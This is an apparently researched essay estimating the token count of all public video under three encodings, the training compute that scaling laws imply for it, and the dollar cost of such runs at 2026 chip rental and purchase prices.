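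The range around this figure is wide, from 2 to 290. Epoch bases the lower end on the assumption that a second of video conveys no more than a couple of spoken words. The upper end comes from a 2023 image encoder that uses 256 tokens and a dictionary of 2¹⁸ entries, which is about 290 text tokens after the same adjustment. Epoch calls the whole range "extremely rough". At 22 tokens for each second of video and each image, 10 trillion seconds of video and about 10 trillion images come to 440 trillion tokens, half of them from video. Epoch rounds this total to 400 trillion.

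Adjusting for dictionary size creates a small problem in estimating compute, because a model does the same amount of arithmetic for every token, however little information the token carries. A fixed-size model that uses Yu and colleagues' image codes unadjusted processes 32 tokens per second of video instead of 22, so it needs about 45% more compute.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, state an assumption of about 30 text tokens for each image or second of video. The figure is the geometric mean of two extremes: an estimate that an image holds at least as much information as about three text tokens, and the hundreds of tokens that image encoders often use. But the video totals in the paper do not follow from it. Villalobos and colleagues start from 500 hours of uploads a minute for ten years, which is 9.5 × 10¹² seconds:

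- At 30 tokens a second, YouTube would hold 2.8 × 10¹⁴ tokens, or about 280 trillion. The paper gives 100 trillion, which implies a rate of about 10.5.
- To get from YouTube to all video, the paper divides by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic. At 30 tokens a second the answer would be about 4,050 trillion. At 10 tokens a second it is 9.5 × 10¹³ ÷ 0.07, or about 1,350 trillion, exactly the figure in the paper's table.

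The table therefore seems to use 10 tokens a second. The image total of 300 trillion does match 30 tokens per image for about 10 trillion images, so the mismatch affects only video. It may be left over from an earlier draft. A factor of three matters little to the paper's argument about text, but it matters to anyone reusing the 1,350 trillion figure, which also depends on the unreliable traffic-share method.

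Speech gives the lowest estimate. Villalobos and colleagues raise the possibility that nearly everything useful in a video is in the spoken words. They take a speaking rate of 100 to 160 words a minute and conclude that a second of speech is at most 4 or 5 tokens. Their own ratio of 0.8 words per token gives a lower rate, about 2 to 3.3 tokens a second. If someone talked through all 10¹³ seconds, the transcripts would come to at most 50 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the 510 trillion they estimate for text on the indexed web. Transcripts leave out how objects move and how people handle them.

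### Why the answers differ so much

The extremes, 5 and 125,000, differ by a factor of 25,000, mostly because a model needs much less detail to understand a scene than to reproduce it. To recognise that someone is chopping an onion, it needs the person, the knife, the onion and roughly what the hands are doing. To generate the same footage, it must also produce the grain of the chopping board and the changing reflections on the blade, and keep them consistent from frame to frame.

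Nvidia processed the same clips at both levels of detail. To caption them, it gave a separate model eight frames from each clip, with a limit of 5,904 input tokens. The captions averaged 97 words, or about 120 tokens. A ten-second clip therefore took at most 5,904 input tokens for captioning but about 109,000 for generation, roughly a thousand times the length of the average caption.

High-definition Cosmos produces far more positions per second of video than Gemini's default produces tokens, mainly because it keeps more detail in each picture. The reconstruction of Nvidia's count has 3.75 slices a second, against Gemini's one frame a second, a factor of about four. Each slice has 32,400 positions, against 258 tokens per frame, a factor of about 126. A developer would therefore save more tokens by using coarser pictures than by dropping frames. The drop from Gemini's 258 tokens to Epoch's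 22 comes mainly from Yu and colleagues' more compact image code, which uses an eighth as many tokens, and partly from the dictionary adjustment.

File sizes offer a check on the two extremes. Epoch notes that ordinary high-definition video takes up about a gigabyte an hour, or roughly 280,000 bytes a second. At 16 bits each, 100,000 tokens would take up 200,000 bytes, close to the size of a second of compressed video. Twenty-two tokens would take up 44 bytes, less than a six-thousandth of that size. That can record what kind of scene the video shows, but almost none of the detail.

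That may still be enough, depending on what the model is meant to learn. A model that learns facts from lectures may need little beyond the words and an occasional slide. A robot that learns to tie a knot from videos probably needs more than one frame a second, so no single number of tokens per second of video can be right for both.

### Three encodings

Three cases cover most of the range. The compact encoding uses 22 text-equivalent tokens a second, which is Epoch's central estimate. The sampled-frame encoding uses 260 tokens a second, rounded from Gemini's default of one frame a second at 258 tokens. The pixel-level encoding uses 100,000 tokens a second, a little below the rate that Nvidia's announcement implies. The last column shows how much each total would change at the other rates described above.

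| Encoding | Tokens per second | Tokens in 10¹³ seconds | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹³ to 2.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Sampled-frame | 260 | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Pixel-level | 100,000 | 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ to 1.25 × 10¹⁸ |

In the compact case, all public video amounts to less than half as many tokens as the text on the indexed web. In the sampled-frame case, it amounts to about five times as many, and in the pixel-level case, about 2,000 times as many. The ratio of video to text therefore depends almost entirely on the encoding.

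The compact and sampled-frame totals include only pictures. At Gemini's rate of 32 tokens a second, sound would add 3.2 × 10¹⁴ tokens, which would more than double the compact total and increase the sampled-frame total by an eighth. A developer could replace the sound with transcripts, which would take only a few tokens a second but omit music, tone of voice and background noise.

The pixel-level case is the most likely to be too high. The Cosmos models use about 10,900 tokens for each second of video at the resolution Nvidia used for the later stages of training, which would cut the total to 1.1 × 10¹⁷ tokens, and Cosmos 3 may use fewer still. The footage would also have to be prepared before training. According to Liu's announcement, Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can process 20 million hours of video in 14 days. At that pace, 10¹³ seconds would take more than five years.

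## How much compute training on all video would take

Multiplying tokens by parameters and by six gives the compute needed to train on all 10¹³ seconds of public video. The compact encoding uses 22 tokens a second, or 2.2 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. A fixed-size model of 100 billion parameters needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁴ = 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A compute-optimal model, with one parameter for every 20 tokens, has 11 trillion parameters and needs 6 × 1.1 × 10¹³ × 2.2 × 10¹⁴ = 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The table shows the same calculations for the other two encodings. All the estimates are for a single pass through the data.

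| Encoding | Model | Tokens (D) | Parameters (N) | Tokens per parameter | Compute, 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | Fixed-size | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹¹ | 2,200 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Sampled-frame | Fixed-size | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹¹ | 26,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Pixel-level | Fixed-size | 10¹⁸ | 10¹¹ | 10 million | 6 × 10²⁹ |
| Compact | Compute-optimal | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 20 | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
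| Sampled-frame | Compute-optimal | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 20 | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Pixel-level | Compute-optimal | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 20 | 3 × 10³⁵ |

The compute required depends as much on whether the model has to grow with the data as on how the video is encoded. For a fixed-size model, switching from the compact to the pixel-level encoding multiplies compute by about 4,500. Switching from a fixed-size to a compute-optimal model multiplies it by 110 for the compact encoding, 1,300 for sampled frames and 500,000 for the pixel-level encoding. The compute-optimal model for the pixel-level encoding would have almost 300,000 times as many parameters as GPT-3.

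Errors in the token count also matter more for the compute-optimal model, because its training compute grows with the square of that count. Epoch AI's range of 2 to 290 text-equivalent tokens per second, a factor of 145, puts the compact fixed-size run between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but the compute-optimal run between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 2.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Adding sound at Gemini's rate would raise the compact compute-optimal figure about sixfold, to 8.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

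### The largest known runs

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The compact fixed-size run needs about a quarter of that, so by this measure a developer with access to the footage could already have trained a 100-billion-parameter model on a coarse version of all public video. The sampled-frame fixed-size run needs about three times as much compute as Grok 4, and the compact compute-optimal run needs about 29 times as much.

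Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest training run. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so outsiders usually estimate it from the number of chips. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, estimates about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, assuming about 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of full speed for three and a half months. The same method gives 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the 400,000 to 500,000 newer Nvidia chips that the post expected at a single OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. OpenAI may never have used all of that capacity for one run.

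At 40% of full speed, the Abilene system would perform about 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. It would finish the fixed-size runs in about three and a half days with the compact encoding, 41 days with the sampled-frame encoding and 43 years with the pixel-level encoding. The compute-optimal runs would take about a year, 150 years and 22 million years, respectively.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a compute-optimal run on the whole effective stock of public text, about 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens after filtering and some repetition, would need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is more than three times what a compute-optimal run on all video would need in the compact encoding, but less than it would need in either of the other two.

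### Does the rule of 20 hold for video?

Some video researchers have adopted the ratio from text. In *VideoFlexTok* (2026), a paper on a video tokenizer, the researchers trained models of several sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter and said they were assuming that the text ratio applies to video. As a precaution, they also trained one model at four times that ratio.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) is the earliest large study of the question. The team, at OpenAI, collected about 100 hours of web video in 700,000 clips of 16 frames each. They shrank every frame to 64 × 64 pixels and encoded it as 256 tokens, so each clip became 4,096 tokens. They then trained models to predict the next token and found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.71. Images, mathematics and text all gave exponents near 0.7, which implied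 that data should grow only as model size to the power 0.4.

Under that law, training on the compact token total for all public video would take a model of about 3 × 10¹⁷ parameters and 4 × 10³² FLOP, more than 20,000 times the compute under the rule of 20. These results are absurd, probably because the exponent is wrong. The text exponent in the comparison came from the 2020 language study that Hoffmann and colleagues later overturned, and much the same team did the work on video. If the text exponent was too high, the video exponent probably was too.

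Later work on video diffusion models points the other way. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, trained models at five compute budgets between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and looked for the best size at each. They got

N = 1.5787 × C^0.4146,

so the model should grow more slowly than the data. Combined with the 6ND formula, this gives about 65 tokens per parameter at the smallest budget and about 110 at the largest. To test the law, the team trained a model of 0.72 billion parameters, close to the predicted best size, on 140 billion tokens. That is about 195 tokens per parameter, or ten times the Chinchilla ratio, and the loss came within 0.15% of the prediction.

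Much of the difference may come from tuning. Yin and colleagues found that video diffusion models are unusually sensitive to the learning rate (how far each step shifts the parameters) and the batch size (how much data goes into each step). They fitted separate formulas for the best value of each. When they kept both settings fixed, as many scaling studies do, the predicted best model size was larger, and the gap widened with compute. At 10²² FLOP, the predicted best model is 39.9% smaller with tuned settings than with fixed ones.

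The next table applies the law to the token totals.

| Encoding | Parameters at 20 tokens each | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters under the law of Yin and colleagues | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 110 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Sampled-frame | 130 trillion | 2 × 10³⁰ | 640 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
| Pixel-level | 50,000 trillion | 3 × 10³⁵ | 43 trillion | 2.6 × 10³² |

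If the law held, the best model for the compact encoding would be almost exactly the same size as the fixed-size model. But it may not hold at this scale, because even the smallest compute figure in the last column is about 250,000 times that of the test run. Yin and colleagues also warn that results from small models on low-resolution video may not carry over to larger models and higher-resolution video. And the law describes diffusion models, which resemble the pixel-level case much more than the compact one.

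A newer study of the same kind of model gives a very different ratio of tokens to parameters. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained more than 200 video diffusion models, with 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters, on dashcam footage. They used the results to plan a run with 9 billion parameters, and predicted that the compute-optimal amount of data was about 10 million clips of 2.5 seconds. Training would take 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is only about 3 tokens per parameter by the 6ND formula. For the same compute, the law of Yin and colleagues gives an optimal model size of about 0.9 billion parameters.

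In the driving study, training beyond 10 million clips could gain little, and only a larger model could lower the loss much further. Each model size had a floor, the lowest loss it could reach however long it trained. The floor was 0.147 for the smallest model and 0.078 for the 1.1-billion-parameter model, which was only about 0.005 above its floor after 10 million clips. The study's exponents alone would seem to favour small models, because the gap to the lowest achievable loss shrank as training length to the power 0.74 with model size fixed, but only as model size to the power 0.21 with training length fixed.

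The finished 9-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 0.0781, compared with a prediction of 0.0753. Extending the study's curve for the 1.1-billion-parameter model to the same total compute gives a loss of about 0.079. The two sizes have nearly the same loss, which helps explain how two studies could disagree tenfold about the best size. Yin and colleagues also found that loss changes little when the model is somewhat larger or smaller than the optimum. A developer could therefore choose a model up to about ten times smaller than the rule recommends with little increase in loss.

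Models that predict video token by token may give a more relevant ratio, since they work like language models. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), also on driving, used 576 tokens per frame and two frames a second. It trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 60 million clips, or about 230 tokens per parameter, but the clips overlap, so only about 30 of those 230 tokens are distinct. According to the paper's scaling law, the model still needed more data.

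However, that law is based on checkpoints from models of only two sizes, and its stated optimum is inconsistent with its fitted exponents. In the stated optimum, data grows as model size to the power 0.96, but the exponents imply a power of about 1.18. Both powers are close enough to 1 to be compatible with a fixed ratio of data to model size, but neither is a reliable guide to that ratio.

### Models trained on text and video together

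A developer would be more likely to train a model on video and text together than on video alone. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this from scratch in *Beyond Language Modeling*, using next-token prediction for text and diffusion for pictures. Their data included YouTube video at one frame a second, the same rate as the sampled-frame encoding. They found that the best amount of data grew as compute to the power 0.63 for vision and 0.53 for language.

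With a thousand times more compute, the vision exponent implies about 78 times more data and a model 13 times larger, so tokens per parameter rise sixfold. With the language exponent, they rise by only about 50%. However, the team measured the vision loss on still images, so the result doesn't account for anything specific to motion.

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) does not report this asymmetry for vision. The best model size and amount of data both grow as compute to the power 0.50, as in the Chinchilla rule. For sound, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.62 and the amount of data as compute to the power 0.38, so a developer who added the soundtracks might want a larger model.

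A model trained on both text and video has a single size, even if the best size for text differs from the best size for video. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) therefore fits separate scaling laws for text and multimodal data using the same jointly trained models, and varies the mixture of the two. *More Than Seeing* (2026) adds a control with the visual content removed, to separate the effect of the pictures from that of the accompanying text.

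Existing video training runs are too small to establish the best ratio of tokens to parameters. *An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos* (Rajasegaran, Radosavovic and colleagues, 2025) used more than a trillion visual tokens, less than 1% of even the compact total. The better-tuned diffusion study and one of the two multimodal studies found optimal ratios above 20 tokens per parameter, while the driving diffusion study found a lower one. The rule of 20 is a reasonable central assumption, but the compute-optimal figures could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

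### Long clips and dropped tokens

For long clips, the cost of attention can far exceed the 6ND figure. For their diffusion models, Yin and colleagues include it by counting the compute per token as

¾ × N × (7 + n/d),

where n is the number of tokens the model takes in at once and d is its width. When n equals d, this is exactly 6N. The table shows how far it departs from 6N for a model 8,192 values wide.

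| Clip | Tokens at once | Compute as a multiple of 6N |
|---|---|---|
| One minute, compact | 1,320 | 0.9 |
| One hour, compact | 79,200 | 2.1 |
| One minute, sampled-frame | 15,600 | 1.1 |
| One hour, sampled-frame | 936,000 | 15 |
| Ten seconds, pixel-level | 1 million | 16 |
| One minute, pixel-level | 6 million | 92 |

Other designs give somewhat different numbers but the same pattern. A developer can train on the two coarser encodings with close to 6ND compute by cutting videos into clips of a few minutes, but the model then isn't trained on how the start of a film relates to its end. At pixel level, even ten-second clips take a lot of compute.

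Researchers usually avoid this much computation by restricting attention. Henighan and colleagues alternated between layers that compared nearby tokens and layers that compared tokens at fixed intervals. Besnier and colleagues' driving model compares tokens within each frame and then separately across time. *VaViM and VaVAM* limits clips to eight frames.

Dropping tokens reduces the compute more directly. *ARVideo* (2024) grouped the tokens of each clip into clusters and left out the last one. Training took 127 hours, compared with 145 for VideoMAE, an established method in which the model fills in hidden parts of a video. That 12% reduction hardly changes estimates like these. If a model could learn equally well from a tenth of the tokens, the compute would fall to a tenth for a model of fixed size and to a hundredth for a compute-optimal one. Nobody knows whether that is possible for video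 as varied as YouTube's.

### Sparse models

Mixture-of-experts models save compute but need more data. *Slowdown After 2028* cites a 2025 paper on the best ratio of tokens to active parameters at different levels of sparsity. A model that uses one in eight of its parameters for each token needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model, and one that uses one in 32 needs about six times as many. The post multiplies these figures by 40 tokens per parameter, the ratio Meta measured for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, to get 120 and 240.

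A greater need for data is a disadvantage when training on text, which is running short, but it reduces the compute needed to train on all video, where tokens are plentiful. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the compact compute-optimal run would take 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 1.5 × 10²⁸, and the sampled-frame run 1.7 × 10²⁹ instead of 2 × 10³⁰. In the compact case, the model would have about 0.9 trillion active parameters and 29 trillion in total, all of which the developer would still have to store and update during training.

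Sparsity may suit video in another way. Tong and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts design narrowed the difference between vision and language. Language benefits from a large total parameter count, and vision from training on many tokens. A sparse model can provide both without using every parameter on every token.

The forum post also estimates that if spending kept growing until 2028, the largest system could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 240 tokens per active parameter, that model would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ tokens, far more than the available text. The author suggests that developers might use some of the compute on video instead. All public video in the sampled-frame encoding would supply nearly twice as many tokens as the model would need.

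### Training a small model on extra data

Developers often overtrain a model, meaning they give it more than the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, to make it cheaper to use. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by about 10 times and the 8-billion-parameter version by close to 100 times.

The fixed-size model has 2,200 tokens per parameter in the compact encoding, so it is overtrained by a factor of 110, slightly more than the smaller Llama 3. In the sampled-frame encoding the factor is 1,300, and in the pixel-level encoding it is 500,000, which nobody has tried at any comparable scale.

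Villalobos and colleagues use a simple economic model to ask how much overtraining pays. A developer has a fixed amount of compute, C₀, and divides it between training the model and serving it to customers:

6ND + 2NI = C₀,

where I is the number of tokens the model processes for customers. Demand rises as the model's loss falls and drops as the price goes up. If customers care little about price, the most profitable choice is close to the Chinchilla ratio. If they are more sensitive to it, the best choice is to overtrain by about five times, and with a still stronger response to price and quality, by about 100 times at the scale of the largest runs of 2024. The team considers five times a reasonable guess. That would cut the compute-optimal figures for video to a fifth, or 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the compact case.

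The ratio may now be higher because many systems make several attempts at a problem before producing a final answer, which multiplies the compute needed to run a large model. According to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), overtraining becomes the best use of compute once the calculation includes those attempts.

However, a model's size limits how much it can learn. If video followed the corrected Chinchilla equation of Besiroglu and colleagues, the limited size of a 100-billion-parameter model would add about 0.07 to its loss, whatever the amount of data. The limit on data would add only about 0.012 in the compact case and 0.005 in the sampled-frame case. The finer sampled-frame encoding would therefore take twelve times as much compute and lower the loss by less than 0.01. The equation describes text and treats all tokens as equally informative, so it misses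 any benefit from the extra detail in the pictures. But it suggests that a developer with spare compute should enlarge the model before training it on many more tokens.

### Training a large model on too little data

Most developers are limited by data rather than compute, because they can get only about 1% of the video. In the compact encoding, that is 2.2 × 10¹² tokens. The compute-optimal model for that much data has 110 billion parameters and takes 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. In the sampled-frame encoding, training takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half of Grok 4's compute.

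Such a company could use more compute by training a larger model on the same data. Villalobos and colleagues examined this option for text by holding the data at 300 trillion tokens, adding parameters, and predicting the loss with the corrected Chinchilla equation. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute this way reduced the predicted loss as much as compute-optimal training with up to 100 times more compute. After that the loss hardly fell, because the remaining error came from the shortage of data. If the same held for the compact version of this smaller collection, the company could usefully use between 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the result would match compute-optimal training with at most 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

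The other option is to repeat the data. *Slowdown After 2028* cites research on text in which about five passes over the data worked nearly as well as five times as much new data, and up to 15 still helped somewhat. Video may remain useful for many more passes. Besnier and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model for the same length of time on smaller and smaller parts of their footage. When they cut the footage from 5,500 hours to 55, they repeated each clip nearly 200 times, but the loss rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. With 5.5 hours and nearly 2,000 repetitions, the loss rose sharply.

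Dashcam footage is unusually uniform, and the researchers expect larger models to need new footage sooner. Even so, a developer with 1% of the world's public video could make use of far more compute than a single pass through it requires.

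## What that compute would cost in dollars

The cost of a training run depends on whether the developer rents the chips, already owns them or has to buy them first. For the same run, the cost can differ by a factor of twenty between these cases.

The rental price is the number of chip-hours (chips multiplied by hours of use) times the hourly rate. The rate covers the hardware, the building, the electricity and the owner's profit.

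The amortised cost is the share of the hardware's purchase price that the run uses up, plus the cost of energy. A chip that spends three months training one model can train another afterwards, so only part of the chip's price should count towards the first model. Amortised cost is usually the best measure of what one run costs, but it assumes that the developer has other work for the chips.

Someone has to raise the purchase price of the whole cluster before training starts. That price doesn't subtract what the hardware will be worth afterwards. Renting the cluster on a contract of several years is close to buying it, because the developer owes most of the chips' value even if it needs them only briefly.

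None of these figures includes salaries, experiments or failed runs unless the estimator adds them.

### The largest models up to 2023

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates costs for 41 models released between October 2015 and December 2023. Each was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The paper also compiles 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 types of hardware.

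Their preferred method is the amortised cost, which takes four steps:

1. Find the purchase price of each chip with its share of the server and the network. Where only the price of a bare chip was known, the team multiplied it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server. They then multiplied by 1.23 for the equipment that links the servers.
2. Reduce that price for the chip's age when training starts. Newer chips offer more computation per dollar, which takes about 28% a year off the value of an old one.
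3. Charge the run for the value lost during training, which is roughly the starting value × 0.32 × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 (the number of hours in a year).
4. Add electricity, including the power for cooling.

Google doesn't sell its AI chips, known as TPUs, so the team valued them at about $5,000 each, midway between an estimate of the manufacturing cost and the market price of comparable chips.

GPT-4 was the most expensive model by this method, at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. The cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices showed almost the same growth, a factor of 2.5 a year, but costs were about twice as high on average. When models trained on TPUs were excluded, costs grew by a factor of about 3 a year.

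On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortised cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. Buying all the hardware used for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, twenty times the amortised cost.

The growth rate is more reliable than the estimated cost of any one model, which could be wrong by a factor of three or four even for models trained on Nvidia chips. The team could check only two models against outside figures. Meta's records for OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3, imply a cost of about $2 million, while the rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model of similar size, the likely cost of $1.2 million fell between the two estimates.

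For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning and evaluation. They estimated that including this work brought total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. The evidence for this range is limited. OPT's developers reported a total of roughly twice the largest run, and smaller models took about 63% of the compute in the BLOOM project.

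When the team included research staff, their salaries and company shares made up 29% to 49% of the total cost, hardware 47% to 64% and energy 2% to 6%. The estimates leave out the data centre building, interest on loans and the cost of acquiring data, which could be large for video.

### From dollars per hour to FLOP per dollar

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Training runs achieve only part of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of full speed, a chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, a dollar buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

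The training run for Llama 3.1, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, is consistent with the 40% figure. According to Epoch AI, the run used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. That is 4.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip, or about 40% of the chip's peak. The run took about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost about $55 million at $2 per chip-hour.

At the same price, Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have cost roughly $690 million to train. Extending Cottier and colleagues' cost trend from GPT-4 gives an amortised cost of about $310 million for the largest training run of mid-2025. The two figures roughly agree, since costs based on rental prices were about twice as high as amortised costs on average. The trend reaches $1 billion around the start of 2027.

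A run using the full capacity expected at OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would cost $5.6 billion at $2 per H100-hour, well above the trend.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Company accounts don't show what individual models cost, however, because a developer's computing bill normally covers serving customers as well as training, and often several models at once.

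### Prices in late 2026

The market price for renting an H100 was about $2 an hour at the start of 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand had jumped, partly because of AI coding agents, and more expensive memory chips had raised the price of new servers.

Buyers and sellers negotiate most rentals privately, for terms of six months or longer, so SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 of them instead of relying on advertised rates. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

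Prices for newer chips are even less certain. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 an hour for Nvidia's B300 on 28 November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* quotes a different index that put it at $7.19 that month. S&P Global Energy, which has begun publishing daily prices, notes that rates vary by provider, service type and contract.

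The next table converts these rents into FLOP per dollar, again at 40% of full speed, assuming that the H200 is as fast as the H100 and that the B200 and B300 are 2.5 times as fast.

| Chip and price | Rent per hour | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| H100, starting assumption | $2.00 | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| H100, completed rentals, October | $2.74 | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| H100, advertised, October | $3.53 | 4.1 × 10¹⁷ |
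| H100, late November | $2.95 | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| H200, late November | $6.88 | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| B200, late November | $9.52 | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| B300, late November, higher index | $10.85 | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| B300, November, lower index | $7.19 | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ |

At these prices, renting newer chips would not make training cheaper. The H200 is the worst value because its main advantage over the H100 is more and faster memory, which helps most when serving models to customers. SemiAnalysis likewise found that H100s could offer the best value for training.

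Lower precision would reduce the cost more. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that could train entirely at 8 bits and keep its chips equally busy would pay about half as much.

### The price of each run

The amortised column below also requires a purchase price. IntuitionLabs (2026), which compiles figures from other price guides, lists a server with eight H100s at $250,000 to $320,000 in August 2026. The midpoint plus networking comes to about $44,000 per chip. By the method of Cottier and colleagues, each chip loses $1.62 of value per hour of training. Electricity, at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds about 10 cents, for a total of $1.72 per hour.

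The last column gives the price of enough H100s to finish each run in four months.

| Encoding | Model | Rent at $2 an hour | Rent at $2.95 an hour | Amortised cost | Buying the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | Fixed-size | $180 million | $270 million | $160 million | $1.4 billion |
| Sampled-frame | Fixed-size | $2.2 billion | $3.2 billion | $1.9 billion | $17 billion |
| Pixel-level | Fixed-size | $830 billion | $1.2 trillion | $720 billion | $6.4 trillion |
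| Compact | Compute-optimal | $20 billion | $30 billion | $17 billion | $154 billion |
| Sampled-frame | Compute-optimal | $2.8 trillion | $4.2 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $22 trillion |
| Pixel-level | Compute-optimal | $4 × 10¹⁷ | $6 × 10¹⁷ | $4 × 10¹⁷ | $3 × 10¹⁸ |

The rise in rents since early 2026 increases every rental figure by about half. The choice of encoding or model size affects the cost much more. At B200 prices, the compact runs would cost about $350 million and $38 billion.

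Owners of newer hardware may pay less. IntuitionLabs lists a rack of 72 GB300 chips, the version of the B300 for large systems, at $3 million to $6.5 million. At those prices, the same method gives an amortised cost of $8 billion to $17 billion for the compact compute-optimal run. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Tom's Hardware reports a price of about $600,000 for what it calls a B300 rack. If that means an eight-chip server, each chip costs $75,000, which is within the per-chip range for the larger rack.

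The amortised figures assume that chips lose value steadily, which they did not do in 2026. Data from the research firm Ornn, quoted by the investor a16z, show H100 rents rising 35% from January (reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*). An owner whose chips kept their value lost less than $1.62 an hour by training on them, but also gave up the rent they could have earned. In a shortage, the market rate may therefore be a better measure of the cost of using the chips.

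The rental market could not supply the largest runs at any of these prices. The compact compute-optimal run would need 3.5 million H100s for four months. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64 H100s or H200s to rent, and half the providers it asked had sold out. A developer that needed millions of chips would have to pay for new ones, either directly or through a long contract.

Experiments could roughly double the cost. At the median factor of 2.2, the cost of the two compact runs would rise from $270 million and $30 billion to about $590 million and $65 billion. That factor comes from much smaller projects, though, and a developer planning a $30 billion run probably could not afford many large trial runs.

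Staff costs depend much less on the size of the run. Cottier and colleagues used a median of $330,000 a year per researcher, including shares. A thousand people at that rate would cost $330 million a year, more than the rent for the compact fixed-size run but about 1% of the rent for the compute-optimal one.

### Comparison with cluster prices

An estimate for a much larger run provides another check on the $20 billion. In 2025 a forum commenter estimated the hardware needed to perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in four months, using the Rubin Ultra racks that Nvidia planned for 2027. Each rack would deliver about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at full speed, so at 40% of that speed the run would need 30,000 racks. At a guessed $12 million per rack, including the rest of the training system, the hardware would cost $360 billion.

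Epoch AI considers a run of the same size technically feasible by 2030 and says it would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the two sources give a range of $200 billion to $360 billion.

The compact compute-optimal run needs about 7% as much compute, so its share would be $15 billion to $26 billion. The $20 billion estimate falls in the middle of that range, but partly by coincidence, because it is the cost of renting older chips, while the cluster prices are for buying newer ones.

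The forum estimate assumes hardware with about six times as much computing speed per dollar of purchase price as an H100 at the August 2026 price. Four months of training would use up about a tenth of the hardware's value, so the amortised cost of the compact compute-optimal run on the new racks would be less than $3 billion. This figure depends on a hardware price guessed before the memory shortage made servers more expensive.

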